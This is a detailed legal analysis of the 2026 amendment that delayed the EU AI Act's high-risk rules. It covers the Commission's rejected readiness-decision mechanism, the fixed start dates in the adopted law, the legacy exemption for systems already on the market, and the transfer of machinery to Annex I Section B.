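In November 2025 the Commission responded to the late standards and guidelines by proposing a conditional start for the high-risk rules, rather than just later dates. The rules would apply some months after the Commission confirmed that companies had enough support to comply, or on fixed final dates if it never did. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition but kept the final dates.

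### How the start date would have worked

Article 113 contains the AI Act's timetable. The Commission's proposal, COM(2025) 836, would have added a new point to it, which worked in three steps:

1. The Commission assesses whether "adequate measures in support of compliance" with the high-risk chapter are available.
2. If they are, it adopts a decision confirming this. The proposal gave the decision no name, but "readiness decision" describes it well.
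3. The high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems six months after the decision, and to Annex I systems twelve months after it.

The proposal also set a backstop date for each group, on which the rules would apply even without a readiness decision. For Annex III systems this was 2 December 2027, and for Annex I systems it was eight months later, on 2 August 2028. The backstop dates also took precedence over a decision that came too late, so the start date follows a simple formula:

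- Annex III systems: the earlier of (decision date + 6 months) and 2 December 2027
- Annex I systems: the earlier of (decision date + 12 months) and 2 August 2028

If the Commission had adopted a readiness decision on 1 March 2027, the provider of a CV-screening tool would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, three months before the backstop date for such tools. The maker of a surgical robot would have had to comply from 1 March 2028, five months before the backstop date for such products. If the decision had come on 1 September 2027, the backstop dates would have applied anyway, because the dates based on the decision, 1 March 2028 for the screening tool and 1 September 2028 for the robot, would have been later.

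| Readiness decision | Start for Annex III systems | Start for Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |
| None | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

A decision after 2 June 2027 would have come too late to affect Annex III systems. It could still have brought the rules forward for Annex I systems, but by less than two months, and only if it came before 2 August 2027.

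William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and proposed texts, calls this a "stop the clock mechanism". The label fits the period before a readiness decision, but the pause had a fixed end, and the decision could only shorten it.

In theory, an early decision by the Commission could have shortened the delay by about ten months for Annex III systems and a year for Annex I systems. If the mechanism had entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the adopted law did, and the Commission had made its decision that day, the Annex III duties would have started on 27 January 2027 and the Annex I duties on 27 July 2027, six days before their original date. This was always unlikely, because the Commission had not yet cited any standards.

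### One decision for the whole chapter

The proposal tied all the postponed rules, from the definition of a high-risk system to the duties of providers and deployers, to a single Commission decision. The Commission could not have started the easier duties first. For example, an employer's duty to tell applicants about a screening tool would have depended on the same decision as the accuracy requirements.

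Other parts of the Act also depended on the classification rules. Article 86, for example, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with Annex III systems. The Commission did not propose to postpone this right, but, as it told national governments in December 2025, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until then, a right like this would have had no practical effect.

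The start date also determined which existing products would be exempt. Under the proposal, a system already on the market by that date would have to comply only if its design later changed significantly, though systems meant for public authorities had a separate deadline. For example, a CV-screening tool for private employers that first went on sale in October 2027 would have missed the exemption by a month if the Commission had issued a readiness decision on 1 March 2027. Without a decision, the provider could have kept selling the same design indefinitely without complying.

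### What "adequate" left open

The proposal did not define "adequate". Recital 22, part of the non-binding preamble, lists measures that "may include harmonised standards, common specifications, and Commission guidelines". This wording does not require any of the three, nor does it rule out a decision based on guidelines alone.

Governments asked the Commission for its criteria. In its answers, circulated in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission referred to its formal requests to CEN and CENELEC, which in its view covered every subject that needed support tools. This suggests that each requested subject needed a standard. But the Commission also planned guidelines as a temporary substitute for the most delayed standards, so a mixture of the two would apparently have been enough. It did not say how many gaps guidelines could fill, so one cited standard and extensive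 guidelines might have qualified.

The difference would have mattered to companies, because guidelines give no presumption of conformity. Providers of biometric systems would have been worst off. If the Commission had based its readiness decision on guidelines, their duties would have started even though they lacked the standards they need to avoid assessment by a notified body.

It was also unclear when a standard would become "available". For the quality management standard, publication and citation were about three months apart, and the Commission could have treated the standard as available from either date when making a readiness decision.

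The proposed test also ignored whether countries had set up their national authorities, although the Commission had cited delays in doing so to justify postponing the rules. The Commission would decide only whether measures that support compliance were ready, and neither the article nor the recital lists authorities or notified bodies among those measures. The Commission could therefore have started the rules while several countries still had nobody to enforce them.

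### Who could have contested a readiness decision

The proposal gave no role in the decision to Parliament, national governments or the AI Board, where the member states coordinate their work on the Act. It set no deadline for the Commission to assess the support tools and did not require it to consult anyone.

When a law lets the Commission fill in details later, the Commission normally does so through a delegated act or an implementing act. A delegated act supplements or amends parts of a law, and Parliament and the Council can object to it. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying a law, and a committee of national representatives usually votes on it. The readiness decision was neither kind of act, so neither check would have applied to it.

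The Commission argued that neither instrument suited the purpose. It said it would only confirm that support tools were available, and the law itself would set out what followed. It would have no mandate to set the start date, because the rules would apply by the backstop dates anyway. This argument understates the Commission's influence. Whether support tools are "adequate" is a matter of judgement, and the Commission would in practice have chosen the date by choosing when to make that judgement. It would also have been assessing its own guidelines.

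Under the general treaty rules, a government or Parliament could have asked the EU courts to annul the Commission's decision, and a company could have done so under stricter conditions. Such cases often take more than a year, so the Annex III duties would probably have started before the court ruled.

### The Commission's reasons

The main argument for a conditional start was that fixed dates had already failed once. In its answers to governments, the Commission said the 2024 timetable had not matched the time implementation required. Setting a new fixed date would have meant forecasting again when the support tools would be ready, shortly after CEN and CENELEC had missed their second deadline. A conditional start would avoid that forecast and protect people sooner if the tools arrived early. The backstop dates would limit the delay and give companies some predictability.

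In Recital 22, the Commission also argues that complying without support tools would be so much more expensive that keeping the original date was not justified. It defends the longer period for Annex I systems as consistent with the 2024 text, which also gave them more time.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, presented the plan mainly as a matter of legal certainty. On 11 November 2025, eight days before the proposal, she told a technology conference in Lisbon that the standards were missing and "need to be ready one year before the next phase" (Kroet, 2025, *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*). She said the Commission was considering how to support industry without the standards but remained committed to the law's main principles. She did not say whether there would be a formal pause. Drafts circulating at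 the time instead contained a one-year grace period in which national authorities could not impose fines before August 2027.

When she presented the proposal on 19 November, Virkkunen said that "standards, specifications and guidelines" should be ready before the high-risk duties took effect, as see.mv's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports. She denied that this was a retreat from the Act's safeguards.

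The proposal did not fully deliver what she described. By her own measure, companies needed standards a year in advance, but a readiness decision would have given providers of Annex III systems only six months. They would have had longer if the standards had appeared well before the decision, but the proposal did not require that. The backstop dates also meant that the rules could start with no standards at all. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) told companies that they would have to apply the high-risk rules only once the necessary tools and standards were in place, but that was true only if these arrived before the backstop dates.

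The Commission did not publish an impact assessment comparing a conditional start with fixed dates. It described the amendments as technical and said there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Three weeks later, the Danish government, which then chaired the Council's meetings, put several such options to the other member states.

### The objections

Companies would have found it hard to plan for a date that could move. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, made this point in *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, which calls the start date a "moving target" because the Commission could bring it forward. SCL, a British society of technology lawyers, similarly warned in *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the uncertain timing could complicate a package meant to simplify the rules.

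The Commission replied that the backstop dates made the timetable predictable and that it would report regularly on the progress of standards and guidelines. It also called 2 June 2027 an important milestone, because companies would know by then whether the December backstop applied to Annex III systems.

In autumn 2026, the provider of a CV-screening tool would have known that its duties could begin at any time from the following spring until December 2027. A cautious provider would have prepared for the spring. One that relied on the December 2027 backstop might have had six months to test its training data, write its documentation and set up a quality management system. Regular progress reports would have made a surprise less likely, but the provider still would not have known from them what the Commission considered adequate.

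National governments were more concerned about the Commission's discretion. *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties* (Bertuzzi, 2025) draws on an internal document with their questions, seen by the legal news service MLex, and reports that they thought the approach lacked clear criteria, predictability and involvement of national authorities. Even some supporters of a delay had doubts. *EU Member States challenge Commission’s plan to delay AI Act duties* (LexisNexis, 2025) reports that governments wanted objective criteria for the decision.

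Parliament and the Council could have fixed much of this without abandoning the condition, by listing the standards that had to be ready and giving the AI Board a say in the decision. In its written reply in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), Bulgaria wanted a stronger role for the Board and the member states. These changes would have limited the Commission's discretion, but companies still would not have known when the rules would start. A vote in the Board might even have made the date harder to predict.

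Some governments also asked what would happen if the support tools were still missing on the backstop dates. The Commission answered that its guidelines would fill the gap and that it aimed to publish them well before December 2027. It added, correctly, that harmonised standards are voluntary, so providers can comply without them. But this argument weakens the Commission's own case, because if providers can manage with guidelines in December 2027, there is much less reason to make the start date depend on standards.

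Industry was divided on the condition. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *AI omnibus* (2026) that compliance is unrealistic while standards, guidance and some national authorities are missing. By that reasoning, the rules should wait for the tools, however long they take. EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025) reports that SMEunited welcomed the condition. Niestadt reports that two telecommunications associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the rules to start a full year after the standards were in place. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, also supported tying the dates to the standards.

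CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates instead and proposed using the two backstop dates. This suited companies because the backstop dates gave them the longest delay the proposal allowed, and a readiness decision could only have shortened it. For a job applicant who wanted protection sooner, a readiness decision offered the only chance under the proposal that the rules would apply before December 2027.

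The condition could also have created an incentive to delay the standards. Companies employ many of the experts who write them, and slow work would have given these employers more time before the rules applied. The backstop dates limited that gain to several months. There is no evidence that anyone planned to exploit it, but fixed dates remove the incentive.

### Why Parliament and the Council rejected the trigger

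The Danish government gave member states four options in a discussion paper on 10 December 2025 (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (part on AI)*, 2025). They could support the Commission's mechanism, keep it but give themselves or the AI Board a stronger role, choose a timeline that did not depend on support tools, or suggest something else. The government also stressed the need to act quickly, because the original start date was less than eight months away.

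Cyprus took over the Council presidency in January 2026 and proposed fixed dates in its first compromise text, using the Commission's backstop dates. It chose fixed dates for "legal certainty and predictability for the market", according to its explanatory note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026). In comments due by late February, Ireland called fixed and predictable extensions essential for legal certainty. Parliament's committees gave almost the same reasons in March, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. Fixed dates were no longer in dispute when the trilogues began, and the law firm A&O Shearman expected in *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) that they would survive the negotiations.

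Both sides argued mainly for legal certainty. The Commission meant certainty about how to comply, which depends on standards and guidelines, while Parliament and the Council meant certainty about when. The Commission's proposal could not guarantee that companies would know how to comply, because the backstop dates might arrive before the tools were ready, and it made the compliance date less certain. Fixed dates at least settled when to comply. They were probably also easier to agree on before August, since negotiators did not have to define "adequate" or decide who would judge it.

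The Council still wanted support to come first. In February, Cyprus added a passage to recital 22 on the importance of having support tools in time, according to a Council of the EU note. But the start date no longer depended on these tools, and the Commission would face no automatic consequence if they were late.

It is uncertain how much earlier the rules would have started under the Commission's version. A readiness decision would have affected the start date for Annex III systems only if it came before 2 June 2027. By late October 2026 the Commission had cited only one standard, so a decision based on a full set of standards would have been very unlikely by the following June. The Commission could still have based a decision largely on guidelines, which might have brought the Annex III duties forward by a few months, but the adopted law does not give it that option.

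## The law as adopted: fixed dates and who they cover

Parliament and the Council already wanted the same start dates for the high-risk rules when negotiations began, but their disagreement about AI in regulated products nearly made the law miss its deadline.

### From two positions to one law

The member states' ambassadors endorsed the Council's position on 13 March 2026 (MLex, *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries*, 2026). That position already contained both fixed dates, according to Hyperight's *EU AI Act Update*. Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees adopted a joint position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and proposed the same two dates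 as the Council, as the European Parliament announced. In April, industry associations welcomed the agreement on fixed deadlines and asked for a quick deal in a joint statement published by BSA.

Negotiators talked for 12 hours on 28 April without reaching a deal, Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports. The talks collapsed at around two in the morning over Parliament's wish to leave AI in many regulated products mainly to product law, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Table.Media, a German news service, adds that negotiators also disagreed over the details of a ban on "nudifier" apps. No one disputed the delay itself, the legal publisher Conventus Law notes.

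The failure still put the delay at risk. If the talks had continued past 2 August, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on their original date, with almost no standards available. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that companies that had prepared now faced "regulatory chaos".

The next round ran through the night of 6 to 7 May and produced a deal, which is why the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) dates the agreement to 6 May and most other accounts date it to 7 May. The ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May. Parliament's two committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

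The full Parliament backed the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, a much less one-sided result than in March. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks the result down by political group. Almost every member of the centre-right European People's Party who voted supported the deal, as did large majorities of the Socialists, liberals and Greens. Most of the Left group voted against. The Patriots for Europe, the European Conservatives and Reformists and the Europe of Sovereign Nations, all on the right, accounted for 135 of the abstentions.

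The Patriots and the Conservatives had also tabled 14 amendments. According to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), Parliament would have voted on these only if it had first agreed to reopen the negotiated text. It adopted none of them. Since the start dates were the same in March and June, the lost votes probably had more to do with other parts of the deal.

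The Council adopted the law on 29 June, at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers. The Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2026) mention no votes against it or abstentions, although they record both for other laws that ministers adopted the same day. Belgium and Greece attached statements regretting the extra time for marking AI-generated content, but neither objected to the delay of the high-risk rules.

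In an attached statement, the Commission objected to the deadline of 1 August 2027 for its guidelines on overlap with product law. It warned that a date a full year before the Annex I duties begin "may jeopardise the development of reliable support tools". That objection is hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's remark in November 2025 that companies needed standards a year in advance. Although guidelines differ from standards, manufacturers need time to act on both.

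Parliament voted for the regulation on 16 June, and the Council completed its adoption on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, which is the date in its title. Some accounts give the date of Parliament's vote or of the signature as the date of adoption. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. EU regulations usually enter into force twenty days after publication, but the legislature cut the wait to three days because the general start date was imminent.

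### The new Article 113

Article 113 still sets 2 August 2026 as the general start date of the AI Act. The amendment rewrote the exception in point (c), which now covers both groups of high-risk systems.

| | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Law now | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a readiness decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
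| Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a readiness decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The delay for Annex III systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, is sixteen months. Some accounts give the figure as seventeen, which may come from counting both August 2026 and December 2027 as whole months.

Recital 40 of the European Union's amending regulation gives the reasons for the new dates. It largely repeats the Commission's case that the support tools and the national authorities were late, and that keeping the original date would therefore have cost too much. It gives no figure for that cost.

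Annex I systems still have more time than Annex III systems, but the gap has shrunk from twelve months to eight.

Another stated aim is to avoid further delays, but nothing in the law prevents a second postponement. Parliament and the Council can change a fixed date by passing another law, as they did in 2026. They could come under the same pressure in 2027 if most of the standards are still missing.

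The regulation's first recital may also confuse readers because it still gives the 2024 timetable, under which all the AI Act's rules apply by 2 August 2027.

### Three sections moved, and other duties depend on them

The delay covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. Section 1 (Articles 6 and 7) defines which systems are high-risk. Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) sets the requirements for those systems, such as data quality and human oversight. Section 3 (Articles 16 to 27) sets out the duties of providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The only part of these sections that was not delayed is Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish guidelines on classification.

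Other rules on high-risk systems, outside these sections, kept the general start date and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. They include conformity assessment procedures (Article 43), registration in an EU database (Article 49), monitoring after sale (Article 72), the reporting of serious incidents (Article 73) and the right to an explanation of certain decisions (Article 86). As the Commission had told governments, these rules have no practical effect until Article 6 makes systems high-risk.

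Suppose an employer discovers in March 2027 that a fault in its hiring tool has caused the rejection of hundreds of qualified women. If the tool were legally high-risk, the provider would probably have to report the discrimination to the authorities as a serious incident, but at that date it has no such duty. A rejected applicant also cannot use Article 86 to demand an explanation from the employer. She would have to rely on equality law and data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place.

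The 2024 wording was clearer on this point for Annex I systems because it postponed the classification rule "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", wherever they appeared. The new wording names three sections and leaves the effect on the rest of the Act to interpretation. Article 86 probably does not yet cover hiring tools, because it requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed in Annex III. An applicant's lawyer might still argue that it does, since the Annex III list is already in force. Only the Court of Justice could settle the question definitively.

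The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. That permission was in Article 10, which belongs to the postponed Section 2. The amendment moved it to a new Article 4a so that providers can use it while they prepare. A company can therefore already use such data to test its hiring tool for ethnic bias, although its duty to look for that bias only starts in December 2027. Strict conditions apply, and the company may use the data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work.

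### Rules that kept their dates

Most of the AI Act started on schedule. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish member who led the negotiations for the internal market committee, told Parliament in June that it was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", the European Parliament reports. Her co-negotiator Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, spoke more accurately of "extending certain timelines".

| Rules that did not move | Date |
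|---|---|
| The original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules on notified bodies, national authorities, general-purpose models and penalties | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
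| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Deadline for older AI components of large EU databases on migration, borders and security | 31 December 2030 |

One of the transparency duties has a short extension. Providers whose systems were generating images, text or other content before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to mark that content as artificial.

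Articles 102 to 110, which amend other EU laws on matters such as vehicles and aviation, took effect with the amendment on 27 July 2026, six days earlier than originally scheduled.

### The exemption for systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant start date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The ban on prohibited practices applies to all systems, regardless of when they reached the market.

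The exemption benefits all "operators", a term that includes deployers. An employer that starts using an exempt hiring tool in 2030 would have no duty under the AI Act to tell applicants about it or to appoint a competent person to oversee it.

The 2024 text contained the same exemption, but with a cut-off of 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The amendment replaced that date with "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". This wording is loose because parts of Chapter III start to apply on different dates. The most sensible reading is that the cut-off for each group is now the day its duties begin, so an Annex III system is exempt if it reaches the market before 2 December 2027, and an Annex I system if it does so before 2 August 2028.

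On that reading, the cut-off for Annex I systems moved by two years, although the start of their duties moved by only one. Under the 2024 text, a manufacturer that launched a new AI-based medical device in early 2027 would have missed the cut-off and had to comply from August 2027, whereas the same device would now be exempt.

Under Recital 39, if the first unit of a given "type and model" lawfully reached the EU market before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, even if the company makes and sells them years afterwards. This is generous by the standards of EU product law, which normally goes by the date each individual item was first supplied.

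The test suits a machine with a model number better than it suits software. A hiring tool that runs on the provider's servers has no separate units, and the provider may update it every week. The recital does not explain when an updated version becomes a new model.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change in design. The preamble to the 2024 Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt system has never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no original plan to compare the change with. A change to the system's purpose is easier to judge. Recital 39 describes the exemption as lasting while the design "remains unchanged", but the article, which is binding, allows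 minor changes.

### Five cases

| System | First sold | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool for private employers | November 2027 | Never, unless its design changes significantly |
| The same tool, launched later | 15 December 2027 | From the first sale |
| The November tool after a major redesign | Redesigned in 2029 | From the redesign |
| Benefits tool for public authorities | 2026 | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
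| AI in a medical device | Before 2 August 2028 | Never, unless its design changes significantly |

The provider of the hiring tool first sold in November 2027 needs only one genuine customer before 2 December. The Act counts any supply in the course of business, paid or unpaid, so a free licence for a single employer could be enough. Testing the tool in the provider's own offices would not count. The provider should keep a dated contract and a copy of the delivered version, because an authority may ask years later for proof that the tool was on the market in time.

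If the provider launches the same tool on 15 December 2027, it misses the exemption by two weeks. The provider must have its documentation, quality management system and conformity assessment ready before the first sale, and employers must tell applicants about the tool from the first day. Two identical products could compete for the same customers in 2030 with only one subject to the Act. Providers therefore have a strong reason to launch in autumn 2027, even if their product is unfinished.

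The redesign in 2029 ends the exemption if it is significant. Suppose the November tool originally checked CVs for required qualifications, and the provider replaces this with a model that ranks applicants by likely job performance. That changes both how the tool works and what it is for, so the provider must comply in full, including with the conformity assessment. A new colour scheme would not end the exemption. Retraining the same model on recent applications is harder to classify, because it keeps the same purpose but can change who gets an interview.

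The rule can also discourage improvements. If the provider finds in 2029 that its tool unfairly gives women lower scores, and can correct this only by rebuilding the scoring, the correction may make the tool subject to all the high-risk duties. Equality law still gives the provider's customers a reason to insist on the correction.

A tool that helps public authorities decide who is entitled to welfare payments is an Annex III system. If it is sold in 2026, it is exempt at first, but its provider and the authorities using it must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the tool hasn't changed. A tool first sold in 2028 must comply from the start. The 2030 deadline was already in the 2024 Act. The legislature delayed the start of the rules but not this deadline, so older public-sector systems now have two years and eight months to comply after the rules start, instead of four years.

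The special 2030 deadline covers systems "intended to be used by public authorities", which leaves it unclear how the deadline applies to systems sold to both public and private buyers. A city council might buy the hiring tool from the first case. If the provider advertises the tool to public and private employers alike, the deadline probably applies at least to the council's use. If the provider intended it only for private companies, the council could argue that the deadline does not apply.

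**AI in a medical device** usually follows the Annex I timetable. Software that looks for tumours in scans is exempt from the AI Act's additional requirements, such as those on training data and automatic logging, if it reaches the market before 2 August 2028 and keeps its design. A manufacturer cannot rush such a product to market as easily as a hiring tool, because the product must pass the assessment under medical device law before the first unit can lawfully go on sale. That law continues to protect patients after the sale.

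Some medical software belongs to both groups. Annex III lists systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first, and these can also be medical devices. Under the amendment, such a system follows the assessment procedure in product law, but the amendment does not specify which start date applies. Read literally, Article 113 makes the system high-risk from 2 December 2027 because it is on the Annex III list. A cautious manufacturer would therefore work towards the earlier date.

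### The objection that more systems escape for good

The delay may permanently exempt Annex III systems for private customers that first go on sale between August 2026 and December 2027, all of which would have had to comply under the old timetable. For Annex I systems, the extra window is two years. If a hiring tool exempted this way is still in use in 2031, the rules will not protect the job applicants it rejects, even though they will have applied to newer tools since 2027.

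The consumer organisation BEUC had a different main complaint when negotiators announced the deal. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that BEUC warned of "dangerous loopholes" because the deal removed some AI systems from the rules and gave the Commission new powers to limit requirements.

Defenders of the exemption can answer that it will cover fewer systems over time without any change in the law. Software companies usually update their products often, and a hiring tool from 2027 that never had a major update would soon lose customers to better ones. Large employers may also prefer a tool with a conformity assessment, since it gives them some protection if an applicant sues. And the state, whose decisions people often cannot avoid, must make its older systems comply by 2030.

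Moving the cut-off is also a matter of fairness to companies. A provider that launches a tool in January 2027 does so legally, before the Commission has cited most of the standards. Under the original cut-off of 2 August 2026, that provider would have had to rebuild a finished product by December 2027.

The 2024 Act weakens the fairness argument because it placed the same requirement on Annex I manufacturers. Those that launched a product between August 2026 and August 2027 would have had to bring it into compliance by the end of that period. They would at least have known the requirements when they designed it, and a provider launching a hiring tool in 2027 also knows them. The missing standards make the requirements harder to interpret, but that is a reason to give the provider more time rather than a permanent exemption.

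The exemption will last longer for some products than for others. The argument that frequent updates will end it is convincing for online software, at least where the updates are large enough to count as significant. It is much less convincing for AI inside physical products, which manufacturers may sell unchanged for many years, partly because a redesign can require a new safety assessment. Annex I systems are therefore likely to keep the exemption longest, and their cut-off also moved furthest. Product safety law reduces the danger to their users, but it was not written to address problems such as biased training data.

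Exempt systems will be hard to count. Providers must register most Annex III systems in the EU database, but they don't have to register exempt ones, so an authority may learn of an exempt system only through a complaint or an inspection.

Recital 39 calls the exemption a "grace period", but it never expires for a private system whose design does not change. The legislature could have limited the problem by giving private systems a final deadline too, perhaps later than the one for public authorities.

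## Machinery and other regulated products

Annex I of the AI Act sorts EU product laws into two sections, and the section determines how much of the Act applies. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. High-risk AI in these products must meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the product law. Section B includes the laws on cars, trains and aircraft. Hardly any of the AI Act applies directly to AI in those products. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under the product laws.

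The 2024 text put machinery in Section A, and the Commission's November 2025 proposal left it there. The adopted law moved it to Section B, which settled the dispute that had caused the April talks to collapse.

### The complaint about double regulation

Machinery law already requires a company that builds robot arms to assess their risks, keep technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity. Under the 2024 text, the company would also have had to meet the AI Act's requirements for any AI that made the machine high-risk. Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, the German machine builders' association, called this "burdensome double regulation", as PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reports.

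ZVEI's *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical industry's association, cites a Commission estimate of up to €319,000 in extra compliance costs for a single high-risk product. The estimate falls to between €23,850 and €40,400 if the manufacturer can build on existing systems, such as one for risk management. ZVEI expects the real costs to be higher. Established machine builders already have such systems, so the lower range is probably the better guide for many of them. DIGITALEUROPE estimates that the machinery exemption saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure is per company, so it is hard to compare with the Commission's per-product estimates.

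DIGITALEUROPE also welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment", but that phrase overstates what the 2024 Act required. Article 43 already made the AI requirements part of the assessment under product law. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, pointed out after the May deal that this integrated procedure had always been planned. The duplication was in overlapping requirements, documents and standards.

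### Parliament against the Council

Parliament wanted to delete Section A and move all its laws to Section B. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) pushed hardest for this, with support from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, according to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*. Merz had told German chief executives in April that he would try to exempt industrial AI where possible, IAPP reports. His coalition partner and the centre-left in Parliament opposed the push, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* (2026).

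Most of the resistance came from national governments. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note of 17 April, records "no support in the Council" for moving every law. It warns that the sectors concerned would largely escape the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future, and that supervision would differ from one sector to the next. Cyprus, which chaired the Council, offered Parliament five smaller concessions:

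- a power for the Commission to limit AI Act duties that product law already matches;
- guidelines on combining the two sets of procedures, with a deadline;
- a narrower definition of "safety component";
- a statement that providers need not look for risks that their system manifestly does not pose;
- a guarantee that manufacturers keep their choice of assessment procedure.

The note asked governments whether, if Parliament wanted more, they could also accept joint standards, an exception for products with only radio-related risks, or the transfer of some laws, such as the Machinery Regulation. Six days later, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that governments had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI.

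After the failed session of 28 April, Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026) accused the EPP and Commission Vice-President Virkkunen of stalling on orders from Merz and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. That is a rival group's account of a closed meeting. The deal of 7 May gave Parliament only machinery. The final law also contains all three of the Council's fallback options and four of the five concessions, leaving out the statement about risks that a system manifestly does not pose.

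During the negotiations, even the machine builders' association VDMA complained in a position paper that lawmakers were adding complicated new provisions to the move to Section B. It would rather have kept the original rules than accept a halfway solution.

| Products | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposals | Law now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Section A | Section A | Section B |
| Medical devices | Section A | Section B, in a separate proposal of December 2025 | Section A |
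| Toys and lifts | Section A | Section A | Section A |
| Cars and aircraft | Section B | Section B | Section B |

### What the move means for machinery

Under Article 2(2), only a few parts of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products: the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing in real conditions, and the closing articles, which mostly amend other laws. The Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision, can apply later. The Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight no longer apply directly to the maker of a robot arm, and neither do its fines.

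In return, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They must provide a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, when the duties for other Annex I systems begin. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* concludes that the law moves the protection rather than dropping it.

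Machinery therefore has a stronger guarantee than the older Section B sectors. In aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account whenever it adopts certain rules, but the Act sets no deadline for adopting such rules.

However, the relocation is incomplete because the list of articles that the Commission must reflect omits deployers' duties. Under the 2024 text, a factory owner would have had to inform workers before using a high-risk system and assign a competent person to oversee it. The delegated acts will amend the part of the Machinery Regulation that governs how manufacturers design and build machines, which is an unlikely place for an employer's duties. Even if the Commission meets its deadline, factory workers would have to rely on general workplace safety law for these protections.

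The exemption covers only AI that is high-risk because of its role in the machine. If the same factory uses AI to evaluate its staff's performance, that system falls under Annex III, and the AI Act's duties for it still start in December 2027.

### If the Commission is late

If the new machinery requirements apply on time, manufacturers will face no gap between the two sets of rules after the transfer. If the Commission is late, AI in machinery will be subject to neither the AI Act's requirements nor their replacements, and the amendment does not return machinery to Section A in that case.

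The timetable is tight because Parliament and the Council have two months to object after the Commission adopts a delegated act, and either can extend this period by another two. To be sure of meeting the date, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the end of March 2028. Manufacturers would then have four months to adapt machines that can take years to develop. If Parliament or the Council objected, the Commission would have to start again. The Commission was late with its classification guidelines, so it may be late with this act too.

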